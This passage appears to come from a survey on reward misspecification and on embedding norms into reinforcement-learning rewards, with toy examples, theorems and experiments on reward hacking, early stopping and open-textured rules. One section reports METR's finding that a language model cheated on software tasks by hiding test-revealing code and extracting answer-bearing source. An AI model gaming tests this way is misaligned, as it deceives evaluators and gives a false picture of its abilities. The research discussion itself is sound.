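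Skalse and colleagues prove that their theorem about randomised policies also holds for near-optimal policies alone. If two rewards differ at all in how they rank these policies, some small change to such a policy raises one reward and lowers the other.

This matters for an agent that learns only approximately, because some of the last small gains in specified reward may make its behaviour worse by the intended standard. Skalse and colleagues' definition doesn't measure how much worse, and they call it "arguably too strict" because it counts disagreements of any size. They also stress that a hackable reward won't necessarily lead to hacking.

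### Why the true reward rises and then falls

Karwowski and colleagues use geometry to explain why optimising an imperfect reward often helps at first. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The points for all policies fill a solid with flat faces, and its corners are policies that never choose at random. A reward is a direction in this space, and training moves the policy in the direction that raises the reward fastest. The difference between two rewards is the angle between their directions, after removing any part that no policy can influence.

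Suppose a robot repeatedly chooses between carrying a suitcase for someone, binning litter and doing nothing. The intended rewards are 3, 1 and 0, but the designer wrote 1, 2 and 0. After subtracting each reward's mean, the angle between the two is about 71 degrees. Before training, the robot picks each action a third of the time.

| Stage of training | Suitcases | Litter | Nothing | Specified reward | Intended reward |
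|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Nothing left to cut | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| End | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

At first, the quickest way to raise the specified reward is to replace idleness with litter-picking, which also raises the intended reward. When no idle time remains, the policy has reached a face of the solid and has to turn. The only way to gain more specified reward is then to replace work on suitcases with litter-picking, and the intended reward falls below where it started. Progress also slows at the turn, because each further gain in specified reward requires a larger change in behaviour. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this slowing happens in general when training always takes the steepest path.

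To check how common the pattern is, they generated small environments, including grids, cliffs, trees and random MDPs. In each, they drew a true reward and a second reward at random and mixed the two in ten proportions to get ten proxies at different angles from the true reward. They then computed policies at increasing levels of optimisation, up to the best policy for each proxy. In 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation increased. Because these rewards were random and not designed for a purpose, the percentage does not estimate how often a designer's ethical reward would fail. The experiments do show that the effect can occur without a complicated environment or a clever agent.

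### Stopping early

The slowing at the turn is also a warning sign, and Karwowski and colleagues base a stopping rule on it. The designer first states the largest angle θ that could separate the specified reward from the intended one. Training stops when the specified reward gained per unit of movement drops below sin θ times the steepest possible gain. Until then, the intended reward cannot have fallen if it lies within θ of the specified one.

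The suitcase robot gains at the full rate on the first leg of its training and at half that rate on the second. The sine of 71 degrees is about 0.95, so a designer with the right bound stops after the first leg, where the intended reward peaks in this training run. A designer who was confident that the angle was below 30 degrees, whose sine is 0.5, would train to the end and get an agent that never carries a suitcase.

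In the experiments the rule prevented every drop, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The loss occurs because the rule stops as soon as any possible intended reward might fall, even though the real one usually would not have fallen. If the suitcase robot's designer had written the right rewards, stopping at the turn would give 1.67 instead of 2.

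Early stopping gives up the ethical guarantee, which requires the agent to reach an optimal policy. An agent stopped early usually still chooses partly at random. If a prohibited action replaced the suitcases, then under the middle one of the three combined rewards, the robot that stops at the turn would break the norm a third of the time, so early stopping would be a poor safeguard for a norm against violence.

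So the designer has to choose between two kinds of insurance. Full training protects against an agent that hasn't finished learning the norms, while early stopping protects against norms and scores that don't mean what the designer thinks. Early stopping also requires a bound on the size of a mistake that the designer hasn't found. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of behaviour, but if the bound is too low the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. (Whether some guarantee can survive an approximate reward is a separate question, taken up later.)

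Norms and praise may deserve different treatment. The praise loop exists only because the definition requires as much praise as possible. If the designer asked for no violations and a reasonable amount of praise, binning the garbage once would be enough, and any weight between 7 and 31.3 would produce that behaviour. The published theorems don't cover this weaker requirement, but they would keep most of their appeal if they did.

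### Experiments with imperfect rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) provided the early systematic evidence in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built nine deliberately imperfect rewards for simulations of traffic control, pandemic response and insulin dosing, and for the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each imperfect reward and scored them on the true one. They mainly varied the size of the agents' neural networks, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

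Larger networks usually scored higher on the imperfect reward, but in five of the nine cases they scored lower on the true reward. In four of these five the drop was sudden. For example, one reward was meant to shorten commutes but measured the average speed of traffic. Small networks learned to merge a self-driving car onto a motorway with a little disruption. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road, which kept the many cars on the motorway moving fast but left its passengers stuck.

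Four of the nine rewards measured the right things with the wrong weights, and only one of those led to a lower true reward as the networks grew. The other five measured the wrong thing or only part of the right thing, and four of those led to a lower true reward. Nine cases are too few to be conclusive, but the result fits the ethical MDP, where the embedding can correct for many errors in the size of a penalty but none in what is penalised. Wrong weights can still do harm, though, because when Pan and colleagues trained a Riverraid agent on a reward that gave too little weight to smooth flying, the true reward rose at first but fell with longer training.

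Some of their agents resemble the robot that stands beside the bin. The designers rewarded agents for keeping a plane in the air as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and some found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without doing anything.

Testing how well the two rewards agree would not have caught most of these failures, because the imperfect and true rewards were positively correlated in all but one environment. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents automatically by comparing their choices with those of a trusted agent, but every detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one task, where guessing would score 50.

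Later theory has moved towards definitions that are easier to satisfy than the one by Skalse and colleagues. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compares an agent with a base policy, such as typical human driving, and counts the agent as reward hacking only if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. With the untrained suitcase robot as the base policy, the fully trained robot is reward hacking (1.00 against 1.33), and the one that stops at the turn is not. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses nearly the same definition and proves that, under its conditions, the best policy for its repaired reward does no worse than the reference policy. This guarantee would be useful for an ethical agent if the reference were a conscientious person, but it does not rule out violations, since the reference may commit some.

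*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a learned reward as a mixture:

reward = α × true acceptability + (1 − α) × spurious feature

The spurious feature is something people's judgements happened to favour in training, though it has no real connection with acceptability. Suppose a polite refusal has a true acceptability of 0.9 and a spurious score of 0, and a flattering answer has 0.6 and 0.8. The flattering answer gets the higher reward when α is below about 0.73. Raising the ethical weight does not help, because it multiplies the true and spurious parts of the reward by the same factor.

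Current language-model agents provide more direct evidence. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, found that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some software tasks. In one case it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. The estimate is about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, over 270 hours if it counts as success, and 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) if those attempts are left out. METR doesn't regard any of these numbers as robust, and The Decoder points out that only five of the 228 tasks are designed for 16 hours or more. The model's detected cheating rate was the highest METR had seen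 in a public model in its standard set-up, although METR believes that prompts can affect the rate. OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's post.

Those tests had a clear goal, which was working software, and their writers could check the result by running it. The model still found ways to pass without doing the work. Hand-written ethical tests, such as a test of whether an agent has been civil or kind, have a vaguer goal and no hidden answer to compare with, so there is little reason to expect them to be harder to game.

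The evidence doesn't carry over directly to the small ethical MDPs, though. METR's evaluation scored the model without training it to maximise the score, so the cheating doesn't show what optimising a written reward does to an agent. A software agent can also write programs that nobody foresaw, while the agent in the civility game picks from a handful of actions that the designer listed. The designer can compute that agent's best policy exactly and watch it before deployment, which would quickly reveal a robot that empties and refills the same bin.

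## What happens in situations the designer's model leaves out?

Watching an agent in simulation reveals mistakes only in situations the simulation contains. The theorem has the same limit, because it covers every state of a finite model and nothing else. A situation may arise on the street that the model has no state for, the model may record two morally different situations as a single state, or the designer may have the wrong probabilities for what happens after an action.

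### A child beside the bin

Suppose a child is standing beside the bin in the Civility Game, so that garbage pushed into the bin would hit the child. No state of the game includes a child, so the theorem doesn't cover this situation, and what the agent does depends on its software. If the sensors detect only the other agent and the garbage, the agent acts as it would on an ordinary street and pushes the garbage into the child. If the sensors report something new, a Q-learning agent has no row in its table for it. A programmer might fill a new row with zeros and let the agent choose at random among tied actions, in which case it would have a 50% chance of choosing a push, since three of the game's six actions are pushes.

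The designer can add the child to the model, but if the child can stand in any of ten cells or be absent, the model will have eleven times as many states. The designer also needs a new norm, since the old one covers only the other agent.

Suppose hitting the child has a penalty of 10, the 2021 rewards otherwise apply, and the child will leave one step after the agent could first use the bin. Using the bin at once hits the child, which brings praise worth 2.4 and a penalty worth 2.4. Waiting a step brings praise worth 1.68 and no penalty. The agent correctly waits if the ethical weight is above 1.7. But only an agent that hits the child gets the best evaluative return, 2.4. As with the robot that could steal bread a step sooner than it could buy it, no ethical policy exists, so the theorem no longer applies, though it did apply to the cruder model without the child.

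(Another response to new situations is an agent that treats them as a reason to doubt its reward. This is the idea behind inverse reward design, which belongs with uncertain rewards.)

### Litter and schoolbags

Extra states don't help if the agent can't tell them apart. Suppose one object in twenty on the path is a schoolbag that somebody has put down, and the sensors report bags and litter alike as garbage. The agent then has to treat all these objects in the same way. If binning litter earns 10 and binning a bag has a penalty of 10, using the bin earns an average of

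0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9

At a large ethical weight, the agent bins every schoolbag it finds. It still does this when the penalty for binning bags is 150, and above 190 it stops using the bin. No penalty makes it bin the litter but leave the bags. If a norm forbids binning bags, no ethical policy exists either, because the agent can avoid every violation only by never using the bin.

Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, ran into this problem with the arcade game Pac-Man, where the player scores points by eating ghosts. The norms first forbade eating any ghost, but Neufeld then permitted eating blue ones, though not orange ones. The agent received a few features of each situation, including the number of ghosts within one step, whatever their colour. It kept avoiding both kinds, eating on average 0.018 blue and 0.017 orange ghosts per game.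 When Neufeld gave each colour its own feature, the agent ate 0.813 blue and 0.020 orange ghosts per game.

The merged states make the agent too cautious here and too bold in the schoolbag example. Which error occurs depends on how common each situation is and how much reward it brings.

### Wrong probabilities

Even when the model has the right states, the designer can be wrong about what an action leads to. In the 2022 version of the game, the published normative return of the Unethical policy is −0.5. This is consistent with a throw that hits the other agent if and only if that agent stands still at the start, which it does half the time.

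Suppose the street has no bin and the designer wrongly believes that the other agent always moves off at once. In this model, throwing the garbage immediately never hits anybody, so throwing and waiting both count as ethical. Throwing has the higher individual return (4.67 against 2.27), so the certified agent throws. If it learned this in simulation, it will hit somebody every second day on the real street. If the street had a bin, the same error would do no harm at weights above 17, because the praise would make binning the best policy.

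An agent that learns on the real street would discover the hits and receive the penalties, but the ethical weight w would still come from the designer's model. If the designer puts the chance of a hit at p and the penalty is 1, throwing has a combined return of 4.67 − p·w, and waiting is better when w is above 2.4 ÷ p.

| Chance of a hit in the model | Weight must exceed | What the agent learns on the real street at just above that weight |
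|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | Throws |
| 0.5 (correct) | 4.8 | Waits |
| 0.1 | 24 | Waits |
| 0 | 0 | Throws |

A designer who overestimates the danger ends up with a weight that is too small. If every throw in the model hits somebody, a small weight is enough to deter throwing there, but on the real street the penalty comes only half as often. A designer who is unsure of a probability should therefore compute the weight from the lowest plausible value, as long as it isn't zero.

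### How context enters the 2022 recipe

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues recognised in 2022 that the same action can be acceptable in one context and wrong in another. In their method, however, norms and praise scores attach to actions alone, so context enters only through the list of actions available in each state. Their game therefore treats "hit" as a separate action, defined as throwing the garbage so that it hits the other agent, rather than as a push that is harmful when somebody is in the way.

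An exception also requires a new action. Suppose an ambulance is stuck behind the garbage. The agent should push the garbage aside at once, but binning it still scores 1 and pushing it aside scores 0, so the certified agent carries the garbage to the bin while the ambulance waits. Permitting the agent to push it aside would change nothing, since permissions don't affect the reward. The designer has to add an action, "clear the way for an ambulance", that is available only in states with an ambulance, and make it obligatory. Each relevant yes-or-no circumstance can double the number of versions of an action, so five circumstances may require 32 versions of a single action.

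This limit comes from the recipe, not from the 2021 theorem, which applies to any reward that depends on the state and the action. A designer who writes the reward by hand can therefore change it in the states with an ambulance. With either method, someone has to anticipate the ambulance.

### Vehicles in the park

Legal philosophers disagree about whether rule-makers can think of every exception in advance. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart discusses a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car, and a closer reading of the word "vehicle" won't settle it.

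Hart called this the *open texture* of rules and gave two reasons for it. Rule-makers can't foresee every combination of circumstances, and they haven't settled their aims for the cases they didn't foresee. They decided that quiet matters more than the convenience of drivers, but not whether it matters more than the pleasure of children in toy cars.

Hart granted that rule-makers could settle every case beforehand if the world had a finite number of features and people knew all of them and all the ways they could combine. He thought the real world plainly isn't like that. A finite MDP does meet these conditions, so its designer could, in principle, judge every state-action pair. The open texture then lies in how real situations are mapped to states. Somebody has to decide whether a child, a dog or a delivery robot counts as the "other agent" in the norm, and the program that interprets the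 sensors will apply that decision to cases nobody discussed.

In *The Model of Rules* (1967), Ronald Dworkin argued that all the exceptions to a rule can, in theory, be listed. In baseball, for example, a batter who has had three strikes is out unless the catcher drops the third, and an accurate statement of the rule includes this exception. But he thought no list could capture all the ways in which other principles can outweigh a principle, for instance that nobody should profit from their own wrong. A norm against hitting people might count as a rule in this sense, while civility looks more like a principle.

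Lon Fuller argued that people work out exceptions from a rule's purpose. Hart first used the park example in a 1958 essay, and Fuller replied the same year in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*. He imagined local patriots who want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any definition, but we have to ask what the rule is for to know whether it excludes the truck. If Fuller is right, applying even a familiar word in a norm literally can give the wrong answer, and the 2022 format has no way to state a norm's purpose.

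Machines can also learn exceptions from experience. *Symplex* (Deane and Ray, 2025) describes a system that infers social norms from an expert's behaviour and its own exploration, adds them to the reward as penalties, and can later form exceptions to those norms. This helps with exceptions that come up during learning, but it would not have helped with the truck unless somebody had shown the system a memorial.

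### Promises and amends

Some norms, such as returning what one has borrowed or keeping a promise, depend on what has already happened. If the agent has promised to wait for the other agent at a corner, the state must record the promise. Without that record, the agent must either always wait at that corner or never wait there.

*Contrary-to-duty obligations*, which arise only when somebody has breached another duty, depend on history too. They are common in law, and *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) finds several in the European Union's AI law. For example, if a notified body (a type of organisation designated under the law) fails to meet its requirements, the responsible authority must restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation.

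These duties are awkward for logicians. *On How Kelsenian Jurisprudence and Intuitionistic Logic help to avoid Contrary-to-Duty paradoxes* (2018) recounts the standard example, which Roderick Chisholm published in 1963:

1. Jones ought to go to the assistance of his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
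4. He doesn't go.

All four sentences can be true together. In the standard logic of duties, however, the first two imply that Jones ought to tell his neighbours, and the last two imply that he ought not to. That logic rules out conflicting duties, so describing this ordinary situation in it produces a contradiction.

*Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) attributes the difficulty of handling breaches of duty to logics that distinguish only ideal from non-ideal situations. A breach followed by amends is not ideal, but it is better than a breach without amends, so the logic needs degrees of ideality. Parent (2024), in *Report on "Axiomatizing Conditional Normative Reasoning"*, describes the treatment of such cases as a main strength of preference-based logics.

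Rewards distinguish degrees of bad behaviour. Suppose an agent gets a penalty of 1 for hitting somebody and then has a duty to help them up, with a further penalty of 1 for every step on which it could help but does something else. Before discounting, an agent that hits nobody gets no penalty, one that hits somebody and helps immediately gets a total penalty of 1, and one that hits somebody and walks away gets at least 2.

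The theorem also covers making amends, because an ethical policy has to be best from every state, including one in which somebody is lying on the ground. The certified agent would help them up even though it would never have caused the fall. In practice, agents are least likely to learn this behaviour well, since an agent that has learned not to hit people rarely gets to help them up. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) offers a way to test for this. In its example, an agent ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if the cabinet isn't full, ought to place an order. The method forces a trained agent to breach the first duty, then verifies whether the second holds from the resulting state.

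### Automata as memory

Adding an entry by hand for each promise soon becomes tedious. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) gives a general method. For each norm, the designer writes a formula for what would break it, in a logic with symbols for "until" and "eventually". A standard procedure turns the formula into an *automaton*, a machine that moves between states as events occur. A duty to reach the market before sunset needs only three states: not yet triggered, pending and broken. The agent's state then consists of the original state plus the current state of every automaton, and the agent receives a penalty whenever an automaton reaches "broken".

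Neufeld and colleagues tested this on a simulated merchant that collects wood and ore and sells them at a market. The merchant incurred a penalty of 5 for entering an area with bandits and 120 for failing to hand over its goods if they attacked. When the map forced it through one such area, it handed over its goods, then avoided a second area even though that route offered more to collect. The automaton had to be reset after each breach, because otherwise the merchant would have faced no further penalty after the first.

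Rewarding compliance can have different effects from penalising breaches. Neufeld and colleagues found that rewarded agents tended to stall. Suppose a merchant receives a reward r for every step on which it obeys a ban on taking wood, including steps when no tree is near. It can then stay among the bandits and keep collecting r. With a discount factor of 0.9, r must be above 103.1 to stop the merchant from taking wood but below 60.0 to stop it from staying with the bandits, so no value of r does both. The normative reward of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues avoids this problem because it is never positive.

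Memory enlarges the state space because the sizes of the automata multiply. Twelve norms with three automaton states each can produce 3¹², or 531,441, copies of every original state, although some combinations may never occur.

### What a reward for each step cannot express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks a designer can express with a reward that depends only on the current step. They considered three ways to describe a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each, they proved that some tasks in some environments have no such reward. They also gave efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward whenever one exists.

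One of their examples has two states, two actions in each, and four policies, of which three are acceptable. For a moral version, suppose the agent passes two people with heavy suitcases and ought to help at least one of them. Let h₁ and p₁ be the rewards for helping the first person and for passing by, and h₂ and p₂ the same for the second, with discounting included. If the three acceptable policies are to be equally good, then

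h₁ + h₂ = h₁ + p₂ = p₁ + h₂

It follows that h₂ = p₂ and h₁ = p₁, so helping nobody earns just as much as the others.

The designer could praise every act of help instead. All three acceptable policies would then score better than the bad one, but only helping both people would earn the highest evaluative return, so a duty to help one person would become a requirement to help two. The designer can avoid this by having the state record whether the agent has already helped somebody, and penalising the agent for passing the second person without having helped the first. All three acceptable policies then have the same ethical return, and the individual reward determines whom the agent helps.

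A duty to do something exactly once is harder still. Suppose a care robot visits a resident once in the morning and once in the afternoon, and must give a tablet on only one of these visits. Whatever the rewards, the returns for giving it only in the morning and only in the afternoon add up to the same total as the returns for giving it twice and never giving it. The two safe policies therefore can't both score higher than the two dangerous ones. A designer can still make the robot give the tablet in the morning and never in the afternoon, but if something prevents the morning dose, the resident gets none.

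*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several per-step rewards together can characterise any set of deterministic policies. In the tablet example, two rewards would be enough. One counts doses and must total at least 1, and the other counts them negatively and must total at least −1. But ethical embedding adds the rewards together, which brings back the limit of using a single reward.

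Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate's *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2023) proves that a single per-step reward cannot express most tasks of these three kinds. *Modal* tasks concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. One example is always being able to return to the start. An example involving civility is never leaving the path too blocked for a wheelchair to pass, even if no wheelchair comes. Whether a push blocks the path depends on the layout of the street. For one known street, the designer can work out which pushes block the path and penalise them, but the same reward would be wrong on a narrower street.

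Skalse and Abate's result on several objectives is compatible with the guarantee for ranked moral values, even though a strict ranking isn't a weighted sum. They require the reward to rank all policies correctly, including those that choose at random, whereas the guarantee needs only the right policy to come first.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) gives another case in which a return can't separate two policies. Policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches have the same return from the start. An agent that would steal if it passed a bakery, but never passes one, therefore scores the same as an honest agent. The definition of an ethical policy separates the two policies because it applies from every state.

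### A theorem prover that decides what counts as a violation

Neufeld's 2022 method handles exceptions to rules and words that need interpretation, such as "vehicle". One of Neufeld's examples is a traffic code that forbids drivers to proceed at a red light but permits them to turn right if it is safe. To apply this code, a machine needs a rule that turning right counts as proceeding and some criterion for safety, for instance that moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe. Neufeld writes these rules in *defeasible deontic logic*, a logic of duties in which an exception can defeat a general rule.

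At each step of training, a program lists the facts of the current state and passes them, with the rules, to a theorem prover. If the prover can derive that the agent's action is forbidden, the agent receives a fixed penalty. Otherwise it receives 0. These penalties form an ethical reward, which is embedded as in the 2021 work.

Neufeld uses the 2021 theorem to show that a sufficient weight exists if there is an ethical policy, defined as one with the best attainable return on the penalties. Every finite MDP has such a policy, because it has an optimal policy for any single reward. This definition weakens the guarantee, since the certified agent may still break norms when it can't avoid doing so.

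Neufeld also proves that the size of the penalty doesn't affect which policies are ethical. This holds only because all forbidden actions have the same penalty, however many norms they break. The result therefore doesn't help the delivery robot that has to choose between a playground and two lawns.

The small Pac-Man experiment used a 5-by-3 grid with one ghost, which the agent was not supposed to eat. Neufeld trained each agent for 9,000 games and tested it on 1,000. In some tests the prover also ran during play and removed forbidden actions from the agent's choices.

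| Agent | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|
| No norms | 68.5% | 0.851 |
| Penalties in training | 82.0% | 0.142 |
| Live check only | 46.6% | 0 |
| Penalties and live check | 86.3% | 0.001 |

The live check removed almost all of the remaining violations without reducing the number of wins, so most of those violations were avoidable. Presumably they occurred because the agent had not learned an optimal policy or the weight was too small. The live check on its own made the agent much worse at the game, because an agent that hasn't learned about a norm can't plan around it.

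The 2022 version couldn't handle contrary-to-duty obligations. Suppose the agent ought to do a, and if it doesn't, it ought to do b. From the duty to do a, the prover derives that every other action is forbidden, including b, so the agent gets the same penalty for making amends by doing b as for doing nothing.

### Counting violations and ranking norms

Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, fixed this by counting how many violations an action involves, so that an agent that makes amends is penalised less than one that doesn't. Running the prover at every step was also slow, so Neufeld devised an algorithm that builds a filter to replace it, which greatly shortened training. The paper calls Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' account of norms "somewhat primitive" because it can't support more complex normative reasoning. Neufeld gives the example of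 a ban on violating patients' privacy, which has no effect until another rule states that opening a certain file counts as a violation.

The work with automata avoids the prover, but in 2024 it still relied on penalties chosen by trial and error. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025), the designer ranks the norms, and the weights are then computed using the approach that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues developed for ranked moral values. The paper proves that the same guarantee holds for ranked norms.

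In one test, the merchant's higher-ranked norm was to reach the market before sunset and its lower-ranked norm was to avoid dangerous areas, but every route to the market led through a dangerous area. With only the norm against danger, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out. With both norms, it crossed the first dangerous area and avoided the next. The computed weights were 15.5 for reaching the market and 57.5 for avoiding danger, so the higher-ranked norm got the smaller weight. Computing the weights took about two and a half hours, even on a small map.

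The 2025 method also lets a designer suspend a norm without retraining the agent, because the agent keeps a separate estimate of the return for each norm. In another test, the merchant was not allowed to take wood until a permission to take some took effect after 15 steps. The merchant left the first tree alone and took wood from the second.

These methods can express exceptions, deadlines and amends that the 2022 recipe can't, or can express only with extra actions and states. They help less in situations nobody foresaw, though a live check could help with the child beside the bin. Neufeld's check needs a list of facts about the current state but no model of the environment, so it can evaluate an action in a situation absent from training. If the program that lists the facts reports a person beside the bin, and the rules forbid hitting people, the check blocks the push even if the designer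 never imagined a child there.

However, if the program reports only the other agent and the garbage, the prover lacks the facts to derive a violation, and the agent pushes. If the program lists schoolbags as garbage, the agent still puts them in the bin. A more expressive logic doesn't correct wrong transition probabilities either, because the 2025 weights come from a convex hull computed from a model.

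Scale is a further obstacle. When Neufeld moved to a larger Pac-Man maze and replaced the table with a formula over features, a version that gave the norms strict priority stayed in its starting position, where it could not break any. The 2025 paper still relies on tables and lists extending the method to neural networks as a major next step. Somebody also has to supply the rules, and WWTF, a Viennese science fund that supports research on translating norm codes automatically, considers acquiring norms and representing them in a form machines can use a central open problem of machine ethics.

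## How well do people write rewards in practice?

Every method described so far needs somebody to write the norms and praise correctly. Experiments on the ethical MDP don't show how often people manage this, because they usually score the agent with the same reward that trained it. When Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues trained an agent on the Civility Game in 2022, its individual and ethical returns settled at those of the Ethical policy within 1,500 of the 5,000 training rounds. They remark that this "was expected", given the theorem and an algorithm that finds optimal policies, so the run is a check on the proof and the software.

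A wrong reward would pass the same check. If the designer had reversed the definition of civility, prohibiting use of the bin and praising throws that hit people, the agent would have learned to throw garbage at them, and its returns would still have converged to the predicted figures.

Some experiments count misdeeds directly, which is better. The Barcelona group's 2020 study counted injuries and binned garbage, and Neufeld counted the ghosts Pac-Man ate. These counts can show that an agent learned badly or that a weight is too small. But the researchers counted the same things they had written into the reward, so the counts would also miss any harm they had forgotten.

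### How the field encodes and tests ethics

*Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviews work published before 4 January 2024. A search of seven databases gave 605 results, of which the review kept 62, though it gives the figure as 48 elsewhere. Its tables list 22 papers that put the ethics into the reward function and 8 that changed the policy. Thirteen used multi-objective reinforcement learning, the family to which the ethical MDP belongs. Others treated ethics as a constraint on the agent, or as the benefit of a whole group of agents.

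Most of the papers don't name a moral theory, and most don't say who decided what counts as right. The reviewers had to infer the theory, for instance by classing a paper as deontological because it encodes social norms. They warn against "anecdotal ethics", meaning methods built around their developers' moral sensitivities.

Tests of ethical rewards are also unsystematic. Teams seldom share a test environment, and all four of the reviewed papers that use the Civility Game come from the same team. They generally compare an ethical agent with one that has no ethics, which makes almost any ethical reward look good and doesn't show whether one way of writing it is better than another. Many other papers use grids with forbidden areas, which Vishwanath and colleagues found hard to distinguish from ordinary safety exercises. They found only two moderately sophisticated simulations, one of smart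 electricity grids and one of financial markets.

They advise researchers to treat it as established that constrained, multi-objective and safe reinforcement learning can produce much of what people mean by ethical behaviour, and to concentrate now on how to represent ethics in those objectives and constraints. This advice fits the ethical MDP well, because the embedding is solved for small environments but the specification isn't.

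### A task with a known right answer

Measuring how often people write a wrong reward requires a task where everybody agrees on what counts as right. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) uses a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should avoid hunger for as many of them as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty.

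The researchers recruited 30 people from four American research universities who had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research. Seventeen were doctoral students and seven were advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and the four numbers that made up the reward. They could train agents and look at the results as they went. A simple reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise was correct, and every algorithm on offer could learn from it.

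Of the 30 participants, 53 per cent submitted a reward whose best policy was not the intended one in at least one layout of the grid. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 per cent of the rewards were right, compared with 47 per cent when they were in opposite corners.

| State of the agent | Correct reward | Participant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.5 |
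| Fed, but thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fed and not thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |

This reward ranks situations sensibly, with being fed and not thirsty best and being hungry and thirsty worst. But an agent that stands at the water and keeps drinking collects about 0.5 at every step. In the worst layout the food is nine steps away, and the chance of getting there without becoming thirsty is 0.9⁹, or about 39 per cent. The agent earns more by staying at the water, so it never eats.

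Booth and colleagues recorded what the 30 participants said as they worked. Of these, 83 per cent designed their reward by rating how good each situation was, while only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards add up over time. The researchers regard this as the main cause of the wrong rewards. Nearly everybody (97 per cent) also added unnecessary hints to the simple correct reward.

This is worrying for the 2022 recipe, because designers who follow it rate single actions on a scale, as most of these participants did. The praise loop, where an agent empties and refills a bin forever, is the Hungry Thirsty mistake in an ethical reward. Norms should be safer than praise in this respect, since the sizes of the penalties don't affect which policies are ethical as long as some policy breaks no norm.

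The study also found that people fit rewards to one learning algorithm without noticing. Among 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final one was right in at least the easiest layout, 15 had discarded a reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One dropped a reward that gave about 138,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 training rounds for one that gave about 1,000. In a separate experiment, the researchers ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents did with them, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.5. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.04, so how well a reward worked with one discount factor was almost no help in predicting how well it worked with the other.

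Ethical embedding is meant to work even when the designer doesn't control the agent's algorithm, so a reward tuned by watching one algorithm is a poor fit for it. The Barcelona group avoids this problem for the ethical weight by computing it from the model, but the problem remains for norms and scores that a designer has adjusted after watching an agent.

An hour-long task in a toy world is limited evidence about how professionals write rewards, and the paper says that other tasks deserve the same study. But the task was easier than writing an ethical reward, because its goal was one sentence long and nobody disputed it.

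### Published rewards for driving

Professionals with more time have also made serious mistakes. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They developed eight checks for flaws in a reward, most of which don't require a trained agent, and studied ten of the papers in detail.

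One check compares the return of a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with the return of a car that never leaves its parking space. Nine of the ten rewards allowed this calculation, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return.

The second check asks how much risk a reward tolerates. Suppose that a successful trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and crashing halfway −50. Driving and parking are equally good when

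10p − 50(1 − p) = 0

where p is the chance of success. This gives p = 5/6, so the reward favours driving as long as the car completes more than five trips for every crash. If the trips are 10 kilometres long, that is one crash every 55 kilometres. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than the authors' rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest would have accepted a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that driver. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety is beside the point.)

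One defence of low crash penalties is that an agent punished heavily for crashing may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that the designer can start with a small penalty and raise it to its proper size during training.

Ethical embedding would have prevented these errors only if the model contained a way to drive that never ends in a crash. The designer could then write "do not crash" as a norm, and the algorithm would raise the weight of the penalty until no crash was worthwhile. But on a real road every trip carries some risk, so the certified car would stay parked, like the car that ranks safety above everything else. To get a car that drives, the designer has to specify how many trips are worth one crash, and the published rewards got that number very wrong.

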